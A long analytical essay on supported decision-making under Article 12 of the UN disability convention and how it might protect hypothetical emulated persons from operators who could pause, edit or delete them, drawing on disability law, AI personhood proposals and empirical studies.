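Article 12 is arguably about legal capacity as well as skill in making decisions. A disabled woman may make a sound decision to sell her house and still be legally unable to sell it. General Comment No. 1 accepts that some disabled people want only recognition of their legal capacity, without support. It also requires states to stop private persons and organizations from interfering with that capacity.

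Arstein-Kerslake and Flynn describe a case in which a clear decision has no effect. A 22-year-old man with a cognitive disability lives with his parents and looks after his younger brothers while his parents work. He inherits a nearby house from his uncle and decides to move there. His parents worry about him living alone, and he stays for some months. When he tries to leave, his father blocks the door. He slips out that night and finds another family living in his house. His parents have rented it out without asking him, and he has nowhere else to go, so he returns to them. The man knows what he wants and has a legal right to it. In Arstein-Kerslake and Flynn's view, the state owes him recognition of his decision as well as support, and perhaps a way to take his parents to court.

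Arstein-Kerslake and Flynn explain such cases with the political theorist Frank Lovett's theory of domination. A person is dominated when she depends on a relationship in which someone else holds arbitrary power over her. The more she thinks she would lose by leaving, the more dependent she is. Power is arbitrary if no outside force, such as a rule or a rival supplier, effectively limits it, and a rule that nobody enforces doesn't count. An emulated person who believes that leaving means deletion is about as dependent as anyone could be, but the law can make the operator's power over her less arbitrary. Arstein-Kerslake and Flynn think that legal capacity may itself be the outside limit. In one of their examples, a woman knows that her assistant steals small sums from her. She can threaten him with prosecution only if the law treats her as someone able to bring a complaint.

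It is less clear that this protection reaches everyday life. Arstein-Kerslake and Flynn define an exercise of legal agency as an intentional act or omission that has legal consequences or that creates, changes or ends a legal relationship. Going for a walk doesn't qualify, but a resident of a home with a curfew may have to challenge the curfew to take her walk, and that challenge does qualify. Small choices can turn into legal disputes when somebody else controls them. The philosopher Tom O'Shea, whom they cite, uses the term "micro-domination" for decisions that are each too minor to take to court but together have a major effect on a life. An operator would make many such decisions, such as when the sun rises in an emulated person's simulated world and how long her messages are delayed.

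Arstein-Kerslake and Flynn admit that asserting a right once does not end domination, because the relationship continues afterward. Their examples also involve people who can resist with their bodies. A man in a group home refuses to eat until he can return to his old job and his own church. A woman locks her knees when a carer tries to wash her. An operator could switch off an emulated person's hunger or pause her during a protest. So although Article 12 describes fairly well what she is owed, getting it would depend on who controls the hardware and whether she can leave.

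Support would still be useful, though in a different way from usual. An emulated person would face choices nobody has experience with, such as whether to let the operator copy her or whether to accept an edit that removes her grief for a dead husband. Competent adults hire lawyers when they buy houses, and these decisions are stranger. More importantly, a supporter outside the operator's system could act on a decision after she had made it. If she had objected to being slowed down, the supporter could file a lawsuit promptly, even while she was running too slowly to do so herself.

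### Full legal capacity, with help

Under supported decision-making, a person keeps all of her legal capacity, and General Comment No. 1 rejects partial as well as full guardianship. Calling the model a middle path is therefore misleading about her legal status, though it accurately describes the help she gets, which is more than she would have if left to cope alone but stops short of a guardian deciding for her.

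Proposals for AI systems often do compromise on status. Schwitzgebel's *Debatable AI Persons* sets out five ways to treat systems that might be conscious persons or might be ordinary artifacts: no rights, full rights, and three compromises. The table compares the three compromises with property status and the Article 12 rule in the case of an emulated person whose operator wants to delete her to free up its computer.

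| Legal status | If the operator wants to delete her |
| --- | --- |
| Property, with no rights | It may do so whenever it likes. |
| Animal-like rights | It needs a good reason, but human convenience may be good enough, as it is for farmed animals. |
| Credence-weighted rights, where the law thinks it 15% likely that she is a person | It commits a crime that carries about 15% of the usual penalty. |
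| Patchy rights, full in some areas and absent in others | It commits murder, but it may be able to pause or modify her through an official process that would not apply to other adults. |
| Full legal capacity with support | It commits murder, and it may not pause or edit her against her will on grounds that would not apply to anyone else. |

Schwitzgebel finds all three compromises unsatisfactory if the systems really are persons. If each counted for 15% of a human, a rescue worker would save seven of them over one human, but would let six die to save the human. He thinks patchy rights may be the most workable, but notes that in a society based on property, someone without the right to own any would depend completely on other people's goodwill, and that this dependence might in practice turn into slavery. An emulated person without money could never pay for another operator.

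The compromises exist because of doubt about whether emulated persons are conscious. An emulated person is conscious by assumption here, which removes the reason to discount her claims, but a real legislature could not make that assumption. Article 12 does little to resolve the doubt, because its drafters took for granted that disabled people are conscious.

The rule forbids making legal status depend on ability, in either direction. *Examining Batenka's Legal Personhood Framework for Models*, a forum post, discusses a chapter by the law professor Nadia Banteka, who rejects the common idea that an AI system should gain more personhood as it becomes more autonomous. She warns that this could shield developers, users and companies from liability for what the more autonomous systems do. She would reverse the scale and give the most autonomous systems the narrowest rights. An emulated person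 with an adult's independence would get broad rights on the common scale, while the same person would get narrow rights on Banteka's. Banteka's concern is still relevant to her, because an operator could edit her to make her reckless and then leave her liable for what she did.

General Comment No. 1 allows states to restrict a person's legal capacity for reasons such as bankruptcy or a criminal conviction, provided that the same rule applies to everyone. This might help with one of Schwitzgebel's worries, that beings who can reproduce easily and vote could take over an election. A legislature could forbid anyone, including operators, to copy a person without a license. But only emulated persons can be copied, so only they would feel the restriction. The Committee judges rules by their effects as well as their purpose, and an emulated person could fairly object that the rule targets emulated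 persons even though it formally applies to everyone.

### Guardians and companies for AI systems

Much of the writing on AI personhood starts from a different problem, which is whom to hold responsible when an autonomous system does damage. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can divide up as it finds useful, without first settling whether the system is conscious. It compares two roles a human or company can have toward an AI system, owner and guardian. An owner may sell, modify or destroy the AI. A guardian has a duty to act for its benefit, manages its affairs and represents it in legal matters, and the AI becomes "a limited person". The paper gives children and the Whanganui River in New Zealand, a legal person since 2017, as examples of this position.

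An emulated person would be better off with a guardian than with an owner, but Article 12 was written to end guardianship of competent adults. Guardianship is easier to justify for a river, which has no wishes to override. If the operator were the guardian, it would also have a financial reason to stop running the emulated person, despite its duty to keep her running.

Leibo and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their own proposal: when the guardian dies or disappears, the AI is left as an "orphan" with nobody to answer for it. Under Article 12, by contrast, a person whose supporter quits can still sign contracts, go to court and choose another supporter. But an emulated person whose operator disappears may also lose the computer she runs on.

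Since Leibo and colleagues let societies choose the bundle, their approach would allow a legislature to give emulated persons every right that other adults have. It would also allow a later legislature to take back any of those rights that became inconvenient. They suggest that courts could punish an AI agent by revoking its registration or cutting off its access to networks, but these penalties would need rethinking for an emulated person. Revoking her registration might be a death sentence if nobody could lawfully run her afterward, and cutting off her network access would be solitary confinement.

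Company law offers another route. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, proposes that an AI system run an operating company with a fixed purpose, inside a holding company that humans control. The operating company could own assets and make contracts, and people could reverse the arrangement if it went badly. Brensing makes no claim about whether the system has moral status. He is preparing a pilot with limited companies in the EU. An emulated person might earn well this way, but whoever controlled the holding company could still shut down her operating company. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, and Leibo and colleagues both recall the *peculium* of Roman law, a fund with which a slave could do business while remaining a slave.

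Companies may not even ensure that damage is paid for. Claudio Zucca points out, in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), that AI entities cost almost nothing to create. Their owners could spread a business over many of them, each with too little money to pay for the harm it caused.

Alexander and colleagues distinguish two kinds of legal person that these debates often confuse. The law creates fictional persons, such as companies, and can abolish them. Natural persons exist whether or not anyone registers them, and legal recognition as a natural person brings basic rights, including the right to life and freedom from slavery. An emulated person, as defined here, belongs with natural persons. So does the person Article 12 describes, because only a being with a will of its own can use help in carrying it out.

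Critics of AI personhood would resist this. Chesterman holds that states could grant AI systems legal personality but that none should do so yet, partly because neither accountability nor moral worth is currently a sufficient reason. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that natural personhood requires consciousness, which they think today's artificial neural networks are unlikely to have. This argument does not count against a conscious emulated person. They add that even a conscious AI system might have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, because today's systems work somewhat like a swarm. That objection could apply to emulated persons if an operator ran a thousand copies of the same woman, since it would no longer be obvious whose legal capacity the law was protecting.

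### Using disabled people as a comparison

Disabled people have reason to be wary of arguments like this one. Philosophers have often used people with severe cognitive disabilities in arguments about the moral status of others, usually animals. Peter Singer, for example, argues that some animals have mental abilities comparable to those of some severely disabled humans, so anyone who ranks all humans above all animals must give a reason other than species. The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay, whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, objects that such arguments put her daughter's worth up for debate to make a point about pigs or dogs. She also thinks these philosophers know too little about the people they describe. Another philosopher, Licia Carlson, has examined the history of the comparison. People with intellectual disabilities were likened to animals long before anyone used the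 comparison to defend animals, and it helped to excuse cruel treatment of disabled people.

Arstein-Kerslake and Flynn cite Kittay and Carlson's 2010 edited collection on cognitive disability and moral philosophy. They themselves hold that every human being has moral and legal agency, however severe their disability. They consider it more dangerous to deny that disabled people have this agency than to accept that everyone has it and then work out how each person expresses it.

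A fair argument for giving an emulated person legal capacity under Article 12 would rest on the same ground as a disabled person's claim, without comparing their intelligence. Arguing that she deserves legal capacity because she reasons so well would imply that disabled people received it as charity. It would also bring back the test of skill that Article 12 abolished, and it would be wrong about the many people under guardianship who reason perfectly well. A fair argument would also follow Arstein-Kerslake and Flynn, who expressly decline to treat dependence as the essence of disability.

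Chesterman has a related worry, that equating AI with oppressed humans trivializes the achievement of human rights. He means systems that only simulate feeling, but his warning has some force even for conscious emulated persons. Campaigners won Article 12 after disabled people had endured forced treatment and life in institutions, whereas no one has yet emulated a human being. A legislature that wanted to reuse the rule should at least consult disabled people's organizations, which would have practical as well as moral questions. Supporters are already scarce in many countries, and an emulated person running at ten times normal speed could have ten times as many decisions to discuss in a week.

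## How support works and what studies have found

Texas passed the first American statute on supported decision-making in 2015, and its rules are short. To see what a supporter does, suppose a 24-year-old man called Daniel wants to rent an apartment near the supermarket where he works. He has Down syndrome and lives with his mother in Houston.

### One decision from start to finish

Daniel first chooses a supporter. He picks his cousin Rosa because his mother is against the move. He needs no court order or assessment of his mental capacity. He and Rosa fill in a form, based on a model in the statute, that lists areas of life where he might want help. Daniel says yes to housing and money and no to health. The form states that Rosa may not make decisions for him. They sign it in front of two witnesses or a notary, and he can end the agreement whenever he likes.

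The statute lets Rosa help Daniel get information, understand it and his options, and tell other people what he has decided, but it doesn't explain how to do this well. The La Trobe framework, an Australian method for training supporters, is more specific. In their review of research on intellectual disability, *Experiences and perceptions of everyday decision-making in the lives of adults*, Casey, Trayer and colleagues (2023) found three papers on the framework's use.

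The framework begins with knowing the person and working out what the decision is. Rosa finds that "moving out" involves several decisions about where to live, what to spend and whether to live alone. She asks what Daniel wants before she brings up what he can afford, and learns that he cares most about keeping his dog. She then explains the rent as a number of paychecks, and visits two buildings with him, once in daylight and once after dark. She goes through the good and bad points of both apartments and of staying at home. If she mentioned only the drawbacks of the option she disliked, she would be making much of the decision herself.

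Daniel chooses the apartment that allows dogs, although it is farther from work and Rosa would have taken the other. The letting agent addresses his questions to Rosa, and she passes them to Daniel. At the bank, a clerk sees a large payment for the deposit and asks to speak to Daniel's guardian. He shows her the agreement. Texas law requires anyone who receives such an agreement to rely on it, and protects people who do so in good faith from being sued. If the clerk suspects that Rosa is trying to take Daniel's money, she must report it to the state agency that investigates abuse.

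Daniel holds the lease and is responsible for the debt if he falls behind. Rosa's remaining job is to help him carry out the decision by setting up the monthly payment and booking a van. If the bank still refused, she could help him find a lawyer, but she could not sue on his behalf under the agreement.

### Who appoints, what force, who checks

Schemes in other places handle the same practical questions differently. The table compares schemes in five of these places and lists Ireland's three arrangements for present decisions separately.

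| Scheme | Who appoints the supporter | Legal force | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British Columbia: representative | The person | May help the person decide or decide for her, as the agreement provides | Often a monitor, if the agreement covers money; a provincial official can investigate |
| Sweden: personal ombudsman | The person accepts someone employed by a municipality or voluntary organization | None; acts only on the person's instructions | The employer |
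| Ireland: decision-making assistant | The person | Helps; the decision is the person's own | The Decision Support Service, if someone complains |
| Ireland: co-decision-maker | The person | Decides jointly with the person | The Decision Support Service, which registers and supervises the arrangement |
| Ireland: decision-making representative | A court | Decides for the person | The court and the Decision Support Service |
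| Texas: supporter | The person | Helps; others must rely on the agreement | Nobody routinely; people must report suspected abuse |
| Spain since 2021: voluntary supporter or court-appointed curator | The person, before a notary, or a court | Mostly help; a court can exceptionally let a curator decide | The court reviews its own orders, normally within three years |

British Columbia's Representation Agreement Act, which dates from 1996, is the oldest of these laws. An adult can make a standard agreement even if she could not legally sign a contract. The relevant factors are whether she wants a representative, can show approval and disapproval, understands that the representative may make decisions affecting her, and trusts that person. People who would fail most tests of mental capacity can therefore use the scheme. But a representative with power to decide has to follow the adult's wishes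 only when it is reasonable to do so. The Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities would call this substitute decision-making.

Sweden's personal ombudsmen work with people who have severe psychiatric disabilities, many of whom avoid the authorities. An ombudsman may spend months earning someone's trust before they tackle a debt or a housing problem together. In the southern region of Skåne, where organizations of psychiatric patients set up their own service, clients don't have to fill in a form. The ombudsman has no legal power over the client and works for neither the hospital nor the benefits office, so he can take her side against both. However, banks have no duty to listen to him.

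Ireland has the best published usage figures. Its Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015, which came into force in April 2023, still uses a functional test of mental capacity to decide which arrangement a person can have. Hayes Solicitors' *Assisted Decision Making (Capacity) Act 2015* gives a total of 7,823 arrangements up to the end of January 2026. Of these, 5,422 were enduring powers of attorney, in which people name someone to act for them if they later lose mental capacity. Courts had appointed 2,014 decision-making representatives, while only 202 people had an assistance agreement and 185 a co-decision-making agreement. Among arrangements for present decisions, representatives therefore outnumbered the two kinds of chosen supporter combined by about five to one.

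The figures probably understate informal help, since people can ask a sister to explain a letter without an agreement. An assistance agreement also provides fairly little benefit for the paperwork involved. The Decision Support Service keeps searchable registers of the other three arrangements in the count, but not of assistants, so a hospital can't look up an assistant. A co-decision-maker has more standing, but a decision takes effect only if they sign it, and they may refuse if serious harm is reasonably foreseeable.

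Ireland is also closing its old guardianship system, wardship, and the results so far resemble the national pattern. By the end of January, three months before the statutory deadline, judges had discharged 326 adult wards and 1,472 were still waiting. The judges found that 35 of the 326 had capacity on their own and 31 had it with a co-decision-maker. The other 260, or 80%, got a representative. Wards may have more severe disabilities than most people who need support, so these figures don't show how many people in general can decide with help. For most of the discharged wards, the new law changed who decided and on what principles, but didn't let them make the final decision. Ireland told the Committee in August 2026 that it would keep substitute decision-making where "necessary", according to The Irish Times' *Ireland will retain substitute decision-making for disabled people when ‘necessary’,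 UN told* (2026).

Supervising supporters takes staff as well as rules. The Decision Support Service supervised 1,047 supporters of various kinds in 2024, according to gov.ie's *Minister Foley and Minister of State Naughton welcome the 2024 Annual Report*. According to gov.ie's *Minister of State Higgins welcomes Independent Report*, an independent report found the role of the service's director effective, but it assessed how the office was run rather than whether people's lives had improved. Independent advocates, who help people speak up without having a formal role in their decisions, are in short supply. The National Advocacy Service's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 1,933 cases in 2025 and 235 people on the waiting list at the end of the year.

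Spain's Law 8/2021 went further, ending the procedure by which courts declared adults partly or wholly incapable. In *Supported Decision‐Making Inventory*, Membrives‐Barniol, Carbó‐Carreté and Guàrdia‐Olmos (2026) still recorded 57% of 510 adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities in Catalonia as under legal guardianship. They recruited through service providers, so the share may be lower among people who live without services, and some of the orders may have been old and awaiting review. *The RECAPACITA PROJECT*, a study of 77 psychiatric patients whose capacity Spanish courts had restricted, describes a gap in meeting such people's needs since the old procedure ended.

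Professionals may also keep working as before. In their 2023 paper *The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities*, McCusker, Gillespie and colleagues screened 428 publications for evidence that the convention had affected social work, and included 20. These reported only a few good effects. Some social workers still made decisions for their clients, partly because of tight budgets. McCusker and colleagues concluded that changing the law was not enough without training.

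### Supporters who help and supporters who steer

Research on what supporters do consists mostly of interviews and observation. Browning studied 25 people who supported adults with intellectual disabilities under British Columbia's representation agreements. Supporters respected a person's preferences to varying degrees, depending on the decision, the setting, the values of both people and the relationship between them. They liked the agreements for practical reasons, such as getting doctors and officials to deal with them. Few had been offered training in supported decision-making. The study had no comparison group of families under guardianship or without an agreement, so it cannot show whether the agreements made supporters more respectful of people's preferences.

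Casey and colleagues reviewed 81 papers on everyday decisions, such as where to go and what to eat. Of these, 69 were qualitative, 7 quantitative and 5 mixed, and only 11 dealt explicitly with supported decision-making. Adults with intellectual disabilities generally wanted to make their own decisions, with help. Many also felt underestimated or pressured. In one study, some older people had retired because their carers asked them to. In another, parents and staff said they used supported decision-making for choices about contraception, but the woman herself rarely had the final say.

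Supporters can steer a person's decision in ways that are hard for outsiders to see. Researchers who analyzed conversations in care settings recorded staff offering a choice while already acting on one of the options, or ignoring an answer and asking again in a way that led to a different one. A form signed by both people would look the same whether or not this had happened. Relatives were more confident than paid staff that they knew what was best for the person, but they were also often the person's strongest defenders against services. Staff tried harder to be neutral but had to follow rules and rotas and satisfy anxious parents.

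These studies are good evidence that steering happens and of how it is done. They can't show how common it is, because people who agree to be interviewed or recorded are not a random sample. The few comparisons in the review also have weaknesses. An Irish survey found that people living at home had more opportunities to make decisions than those in residential care, but the two groups may have differed in how much help they needed. Another study found that people who made their own decisions were happier. Making decisions might have made them happier, or good relationships might have led to both.

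One of the more encouraging findings was about self-advocacy groups, in which disabled people help each other to speak up. Members of one group said it gave them the confidence to state their preferences in planning meetings. Emulated persons might gain as much from talking to each other, particularly if different companies operated them.

### Trials in mental health care

Controlled trials are more common in psychiatry, though few of them test supported decision-making alone. Francis, Hazelton and Wilson (2024), in *Supported Decision‐Making Interventions in Mental Healthcare*, screened 5,137 articles and included 140. The review covers any person or digital tool that helped patients take part in planning their treatment, so it includes shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient decide together, as well as supported decision-making. The studies used so many different methods, measures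 and follow-up periods that Francis and colleagues could not calculate an average effect across them (a meta-analysis). The table gives their counts of studies with a control group, which usually received ordinary care but sometimes another program.

| Outcome | Studies favoring the intervention | Studies finding no significant difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital admissions | 2 | 9 |
| Length of hospital stay | 2 | 7 |
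| Involuntary admissions | 3 | 2 |
| Depression | 0 | 6 |
| Quality of life | 1 | 6 |
| Feeling of empowerment | 2 | 1 |
| Engagement with treatment | 5 | 10 |

Counts like these are a crude guide because a small trial can miss a real benefit, and several of these trials were too small or had trouble delivering the program. They still suggest that any general effect on health is modest. The better result for involuntary admissions comes from crisis plans and advance directives, which people make before they fall ill. Francis and colleagues describe the evidence as favorable for some outcomes and preliminary for others. That seems fair for psychiatric patients, but it has little bearing on a right to decide. A patient who gains control over her treatment and then refuses a drug would count as a failure on a scale that measures whether patients take their medicine.

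Patients most often said they had gained knowledge, empowerment and control, which were among the outcomes researchers measured least. One patient, however, reported feeling less independent after drawing up an agreement about future care, having realized how much power professionals had over admission to hospital. An emulated person might react the same way if a supporter honestly explained what the operator could do.

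Two of the studies found that coercion could change form. On one intensive care ward, staff secluded patients a third as often after the hospital introduced joint planning, but for much longer each time. In a trial of crisis plans, patients experienced fewer coercive measures overall and spent less time in physical restraint, but staff isolated them more often. The first study did not test whether its result could be due to chance, and the increase in isolation in the second was not statistically significant. The pattern is still relevant to rules for operators, because an operator forbidden to pause an emulated person without her agreement might run her at a hundredth of normal speed instead.

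Two searches of the medical research database PubMed found no controlled trial of supported decision-making from 2025 or 2026. The nearest result was *Promoting Self-Determination in Young Adults with Autism*, a Spanish study from 2025 that compared 12 people who took a course in directing their own lives with 9 on a waiting list. Those who took the course and their families both rated the participants' ability to pursue goals more highly afterward. But families' ratings of whether participants acted on their own wishes ended up about the same in the two groups, at 39.3 and 40.2. With only 21 people, the study was too small to detect anything but a large effect, and the course trained the participants rather than supporters.

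Better measures may help. Membrives-Barniol and colleagues tested Catalan and Spanish versions of a questionnaire that takes about ten minutes and covers a person's experiences, opportunities and supports, with separate questions on making a decision and carrying it out. Answers to the questions about opportunities and supports were more consistent than answers about personal experience. *Taunakitanga Takitini, Reframing Self-Management Support for All in Aotearoa New Zealand* describes a New Zealand team's plans for a case study of supported decision-making with people with learning disabilities. Because it is a case study, it will not settle whether support works better than guardianship.

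A randomized trial comparing supported decision-making with the removal of legal capacity would be hard to run, because it would require assigning some people to lose theirs. The case for supported decision-making therefore rests mainly on the right to make one's own decisions, though outcome studies give some reassurance that support in psychiatry does not generally leave people worse off. Nobody has tested supported decision-making for people who depend on a party that could switch them off.

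### What an emulated person would need from a supporter

Rosa could meet Daniel in a café, understand the lease after an hour's reading, and count on him being there the following week. A supporter for an emulated person could not assume any of this. They would still have to explain and communicate, but four other tasks would matter at least as much.

An emulated person would need technical advice from someone the operator does not pay. If the operator offered Rosa, an emulated worker, an edit to make her less anxious at work, she could not judge it from a list of several million altered connections. An engineer with access to the model might be able to tell her which parts the edit changes, what else those parts do, and whether anyone could reverse it without erasing what she had learned since. The engineer should also find out what the operator gains, since a calmer worker might accept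 longer hours.

To learn what the edit does, advisers would do better to rely on the experience of people who have already chosen it than to test it on a copy of her. The copy would be a person too, with her own reasons to object, and somebody would have to decide what happened to the copy after the test. If people who chose the edit are satisfied with it, that alone would prove little, because an edit that reduces anxiety might also reduce regret. An adviser would also want to know what they did afterward, such as whether they still saw their friends, and whether people who knew them noticed other changes.

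The adviser would need a legal right to inspect the operator's software and the emulated person's own file. The Texas form already lets a person give a supporter similar access to medical and school records. A brain model would reveal far more than those records, possibly including memories the emulated person has never told anyone about. She should be able to limit the inspection to the parts the edit would change, although an engineer may not be able to separate them cleanly from the rest.

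Private conversation is a harder problem. A nursing home resident's supporter can ask the carers to leave the room, but an operator can access any place where an emulated person might talk to her supporter. Encrypting her messages would not help much, because she would have to remember the key or store it on the operator's machine, and the operator could read it in either case. Even if nobody could read a message in transit, the operator could read her thoughts as she composed it.

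A channel outside the operator's control would therefore have to include the computer that runs the emulated person during the conversation. An independent body could move her to its own machine for an hour with her supporter and then return her to the operator, but the operator could later read her memory of the meeting. Rules against reading it would help, as would letting her leave some legal advice with the supporter instead of returning with it in her memory. A simpler service, in which an independent company relayed her messages, would stop the operator from secretly blocking them but would not make them private.

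She would also need time to think, at a speed that suits both her and her supporter. If an operator gave 14 days' notice of an edit and ran her at a tenth of normal speed, she would have about 34 hours to consider it, including sleep. At ten times normal speed she would have 20 weeks, but her supporter would still have only two. A fair notice period would have to give each of them enough time by their own clock. During meetings she should run at normal speed, because at ten times that speed a five-second sentence from Rosa would seem to her to last nearly a minute.

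At ten times normal speed, a six-week wait for an advocate would last her more than a year. An emulated supporter could match her speed and might understand her situation better than any biological person. But the supporter would also depend on an operator, and if the same company ran them both, it could put pressure on both.

Finally, somebody has to be able to go to court for an emulated person while she is paused. A recent Irish case shows what can go wrong when the party that controls a person's affairs also instructs her lawyer. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, will and preferences before the Irish Supreme Court* (2026) describes the case of a young woman whom the judge called Ava. She was leaving wardship, and her half-sister wanted to become her representative for personal matters. While Ava was a ward, a public official, known as her "committee", managed her affairs. A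 solicitor acted for her under a legal aid certificate in her own name but took instructions only from the committee, even about who the new representative should be, although there was some evidence that Ava wanted something else.

The half-sister appealed. The Supreme Court held that Ava could not have a separate lawyer, because the law treated wards as unable to instruct one. It also held that the committee had to find out, as far as possible, what she wanted and tell the court. Irish Legal News' *Supreme Court* reports that the High Court had misapplied the Act's principles and that a judge will hear the application again.

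Ava could say what she wanted, and she had a relative who was free to go to court. A paused emulated person can do nothing, and perhaps nobody knows that she is paused. A duty to report her wishes would be of little use if the operator were the only one who could instruct her lawyer, because she might want to sue the operator. She would need to choose someone in advance, record the choice in a public register, and arrange regular contact with that person. If she missed a call, the person could ask a judge to order the operator to resume her.

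A Texas supporter could not do this, but British Columbia's Act lets a representative hire a lawyer and start most kinds of lawsuit on the adult's behalf. Giving an emulated person's supporter that power need not bring back substitute decision-making if she grants it herself and limits it to getting her running again and keeping her as she was until the hearing. Once running again, she could drop the case. She might also have agreed to the pause, perhaps to save money for a few months, so the register should show any pause she has planned and when it is due to end.

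## Finding out what a person wants when the operator can change it

A supporter who can go to court for an emulated person needs to know what that person wants the court to order. Usually the supporter can ask her. When people cannot answer, or their answers are unclear, disability law has a method for inferring their wishes from other evidence. The method assumes that nobody has already rewritten those wishes. An operator could edit an emulated person before the supporter asks what she wants, and her sincere answer would then reflect the edit.

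### How supporters interpret a person's wishes

General Comment No. 1 sets the best interpretation of a person's will and preferences as the standard for people whose wishes remain unknown. A Canadian disability organization suggested this standard. *Giving substance to ‘the best interpretation of will and preferences’* (Skowron, 2019) reports that the organization had told the Committee that nobody can always interpret a person with certainty, but that some interpretations are better than others. The Committee did not explain how to tell which are better.

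Skowron gives the example of Gary, a man with a severe learning disability who enjoys his life and has been terrified of hospitals since a traumatic experience in childhood. A nurse strongly suspects that he has pneumonia, and only the local hospital can X-ray and treat him. Flynn (2019), in *The rejection of capacity assessments*, describes a general procedure, which in Gary's case might go like this:

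1. His supporter tries every form of communication that works with him, such as showing him photographs of the ward.
2. She talks to the people he has shown he trusts.
3. She asks whether there is a real conflict in what he wants. Someone who refuses what he once accepted may just have changed his mind.
4. If his wishes are still unclear and the decision cannot wait, she adopts the interpretation that the evidence best supports, and explains how she reached it.

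Peru put this standard into its civil code in 2018, in the reform that abolished guardianship for disabled people. Under the code, supporters must consider a person's life history, what he said earlier in similar situations, and what people he trusts know about him. SODIS's *Legislative Decree No 1384* (2018) gives the reform in English.

These kinds of evidence can conflict. *Psychiatric Advance Directives* (Scholten, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2019) ranks them for people who decide on behalf of psychiatric patients. A written directive comes first, then treatment wishes the patient voiced earlier, then the patient's values and commitments. Medical benefit comes last, and is used only when nothing else is known about the patient, as evidence of what he would have wanted. A decision-maker moves down the list only if the item above is missing or unclear, so a specific written refusal stands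 even when doctors think it harmful. The ranking is meant for substitute decisions, which the Committee rejects, but a supporter could weigh evidence in the same order.

A best-interests decision can use the same evidence and treat it differently. The Mental Capacity Act of England and Wales requires decision-makers to consider a person's wishes and feelings, as Donnelly (2016) notes in *Best Interests in the Mental Capacity Act*, but they may still conclude that something else would be better for him. Under best interpretation, a supporter may use ideas about what is good for a person to raise questions about what he wants, but not to answer them. In Skowron's example, a supporter who sees that someone has stopped eating can raise it and argue with him, but she cannot disregard what he says and does and conclude that he "really" wants to eat. Gary might be sent to the hospital under either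 standard. But if he had twice walked out of treatment knowing that leaving would make him sicker, that would be strong evidence that he doesn't want to go, and much weaker evidence that going would be bad for his health.

Donnelly objects that the "best interpretation" standard claims knowledge nobody has. Skowron accepts the criticism if "best" means only "true", but also rejects that reading because interpreting people changes them. A carer might ask "are you really sure?" whenever a resident wants to do something alone, and never when he wants to stay in. After some years the resident may lose the wish to go out, and the carer can then accurately report that he prefers to stay home. Skowron would therefore judge an interpretation by whether the process respected all the rights in the convention, as well as by its accuracy. An interpretation obtained through abuse is not the best one,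 even if it is true, because the abuse breaches the person's right under Article 16 to be free from it.

An edit could do in a moment what the carer did over years. On Skowron's reading, an operator that had removed a woman's wish to leave could not rely on an accurate report that she wished to stay. Most accounts of best interpretation would not examine the edit, because they apply the standard only when a person is silent or confused. The law professor Arlene Kanter, in Craigie, Bach and colleagues' *Legal capacity, mental capacity and supported decision-making* (2019), makes a person's history the guide to her decisions if she could once communicate but no longer can. An edited person could still communicate, so her supporter would need some reason to question a clear statement.

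### A settled will and a passing preference

The psychiatrist George Szmukler has offered such a reason. He distinguishes between "will" and "preferences". A preference is what someone says she wants now, while her will, in words that Skowron quotes, rests on "deeply held, reasonably stable and reasonably coherent personal values". When the two conflict, Szmukler would generally give more weight to the will. For a decision with serious consequences, Szmukler and Bach (2015), in *Mental health disabilities and human rights protections*, ask what the person's will and preferences are and whether the decision is consistent with them.

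Scholten and colleagues describe an invented patient who shows why this is attractive. He is 23 and has schizophrenia, and his family has called for help because he was banging his head against a wall. When the psychiatrist suggests that he restart his medication, he shouts that she wants to poison him. His sister then takes out a directive he wrote a year ago, after his last hospital stay. In it, he refuses older drugs such as haloperidol because of their side effects and says that a low dose of a newer drug such as olanzapine helps him most. On Szmukler's view, the directive expresses the patient's will and the outburst expresses a preference. German law draws a similar line between the "free will" of a person who is able to give valid consent and the "natural will" of one who is not.

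Flynn objects to Szmukler's proposal to use functional tests of mental capacity to help decide which statement to follow. She cites psychological research in which people made up reasons for their decisions only when asked, so a test that requires reasons may reward whoever argues most convincingly. Scholten and colleagues point to studies in which assessors agreed with each other at very high rates. That answers the charge that the results are arbitrary, though assessors who share a prejudice would also agree. Flynn also objects that one person's theory about another's will can never justify ignoring what the other clearly says, and this objection is harder to answer.

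Skowron doubts that people have a single settled self to appeal to. He compares Gary with Kirsty, who has old friends waiting at the pub but loses control when she drinks. After talking it over with a supporter, she decides to stay home. Calling this her authentic wish does no harm, because she settled the conflict herself. Gary may be unable to choose between his wish to live and his fear of hospitals. If his supporter chooses for him and calls the result his authentic wish, she hides that she made the choice.

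Szmukler's distinction makes sense for episodes of illness, which come and go while a person's values mostly remain. It protects an emulated person only against clumsy edits. If the operator gave her a craving for work that clashed with everything else she cared about, a supporter could recognize that the craving conflicted with her will. A thorough edit would also change her other values, making them deep, stable and coherent. The new values would then meet Szmukler's definition of her will, and the more complete the edit, the better they would meet it. Waiting to see whether they lasted would not help much, since at a hundred times normal speed she could show ten years of steady contentment in about five weeks.

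### The patient who chose with his stimulator off

Doctors have already treated a man whose state of mind depended on a machine's setting. In deep brain stimulation, a device in the chest sends current through electrodes in the brain, usually to relieve a movement disorder. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens et al., 2004) describes a 62-year-old Dutch man who had used it for three years to treat advanced Parkinson's disease. He came into the hospital with mania that the stimulation had caused and that a mood stabilizer did not relieve. He was behaving chaotically, had grandiose ideas and serious debts, and was not mentally competent.

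When the doctors adjusted the stimulation, his mood became normal and his insight and judgment returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he could not leave his bed. No setting controlled those symptoms without making him manic. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) add that the margin between the two states had narrowed as his disease progressed. He could live either in a nursing home, bedridden but mentally well, or in a chronic psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself acceptably.

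The doctors asked him to choose while the stimulation was off, because they considered him competent in that state. He chose the psychiatric ward and went to a chronic ward of the regional psychiatric hospital under a legal commitment.

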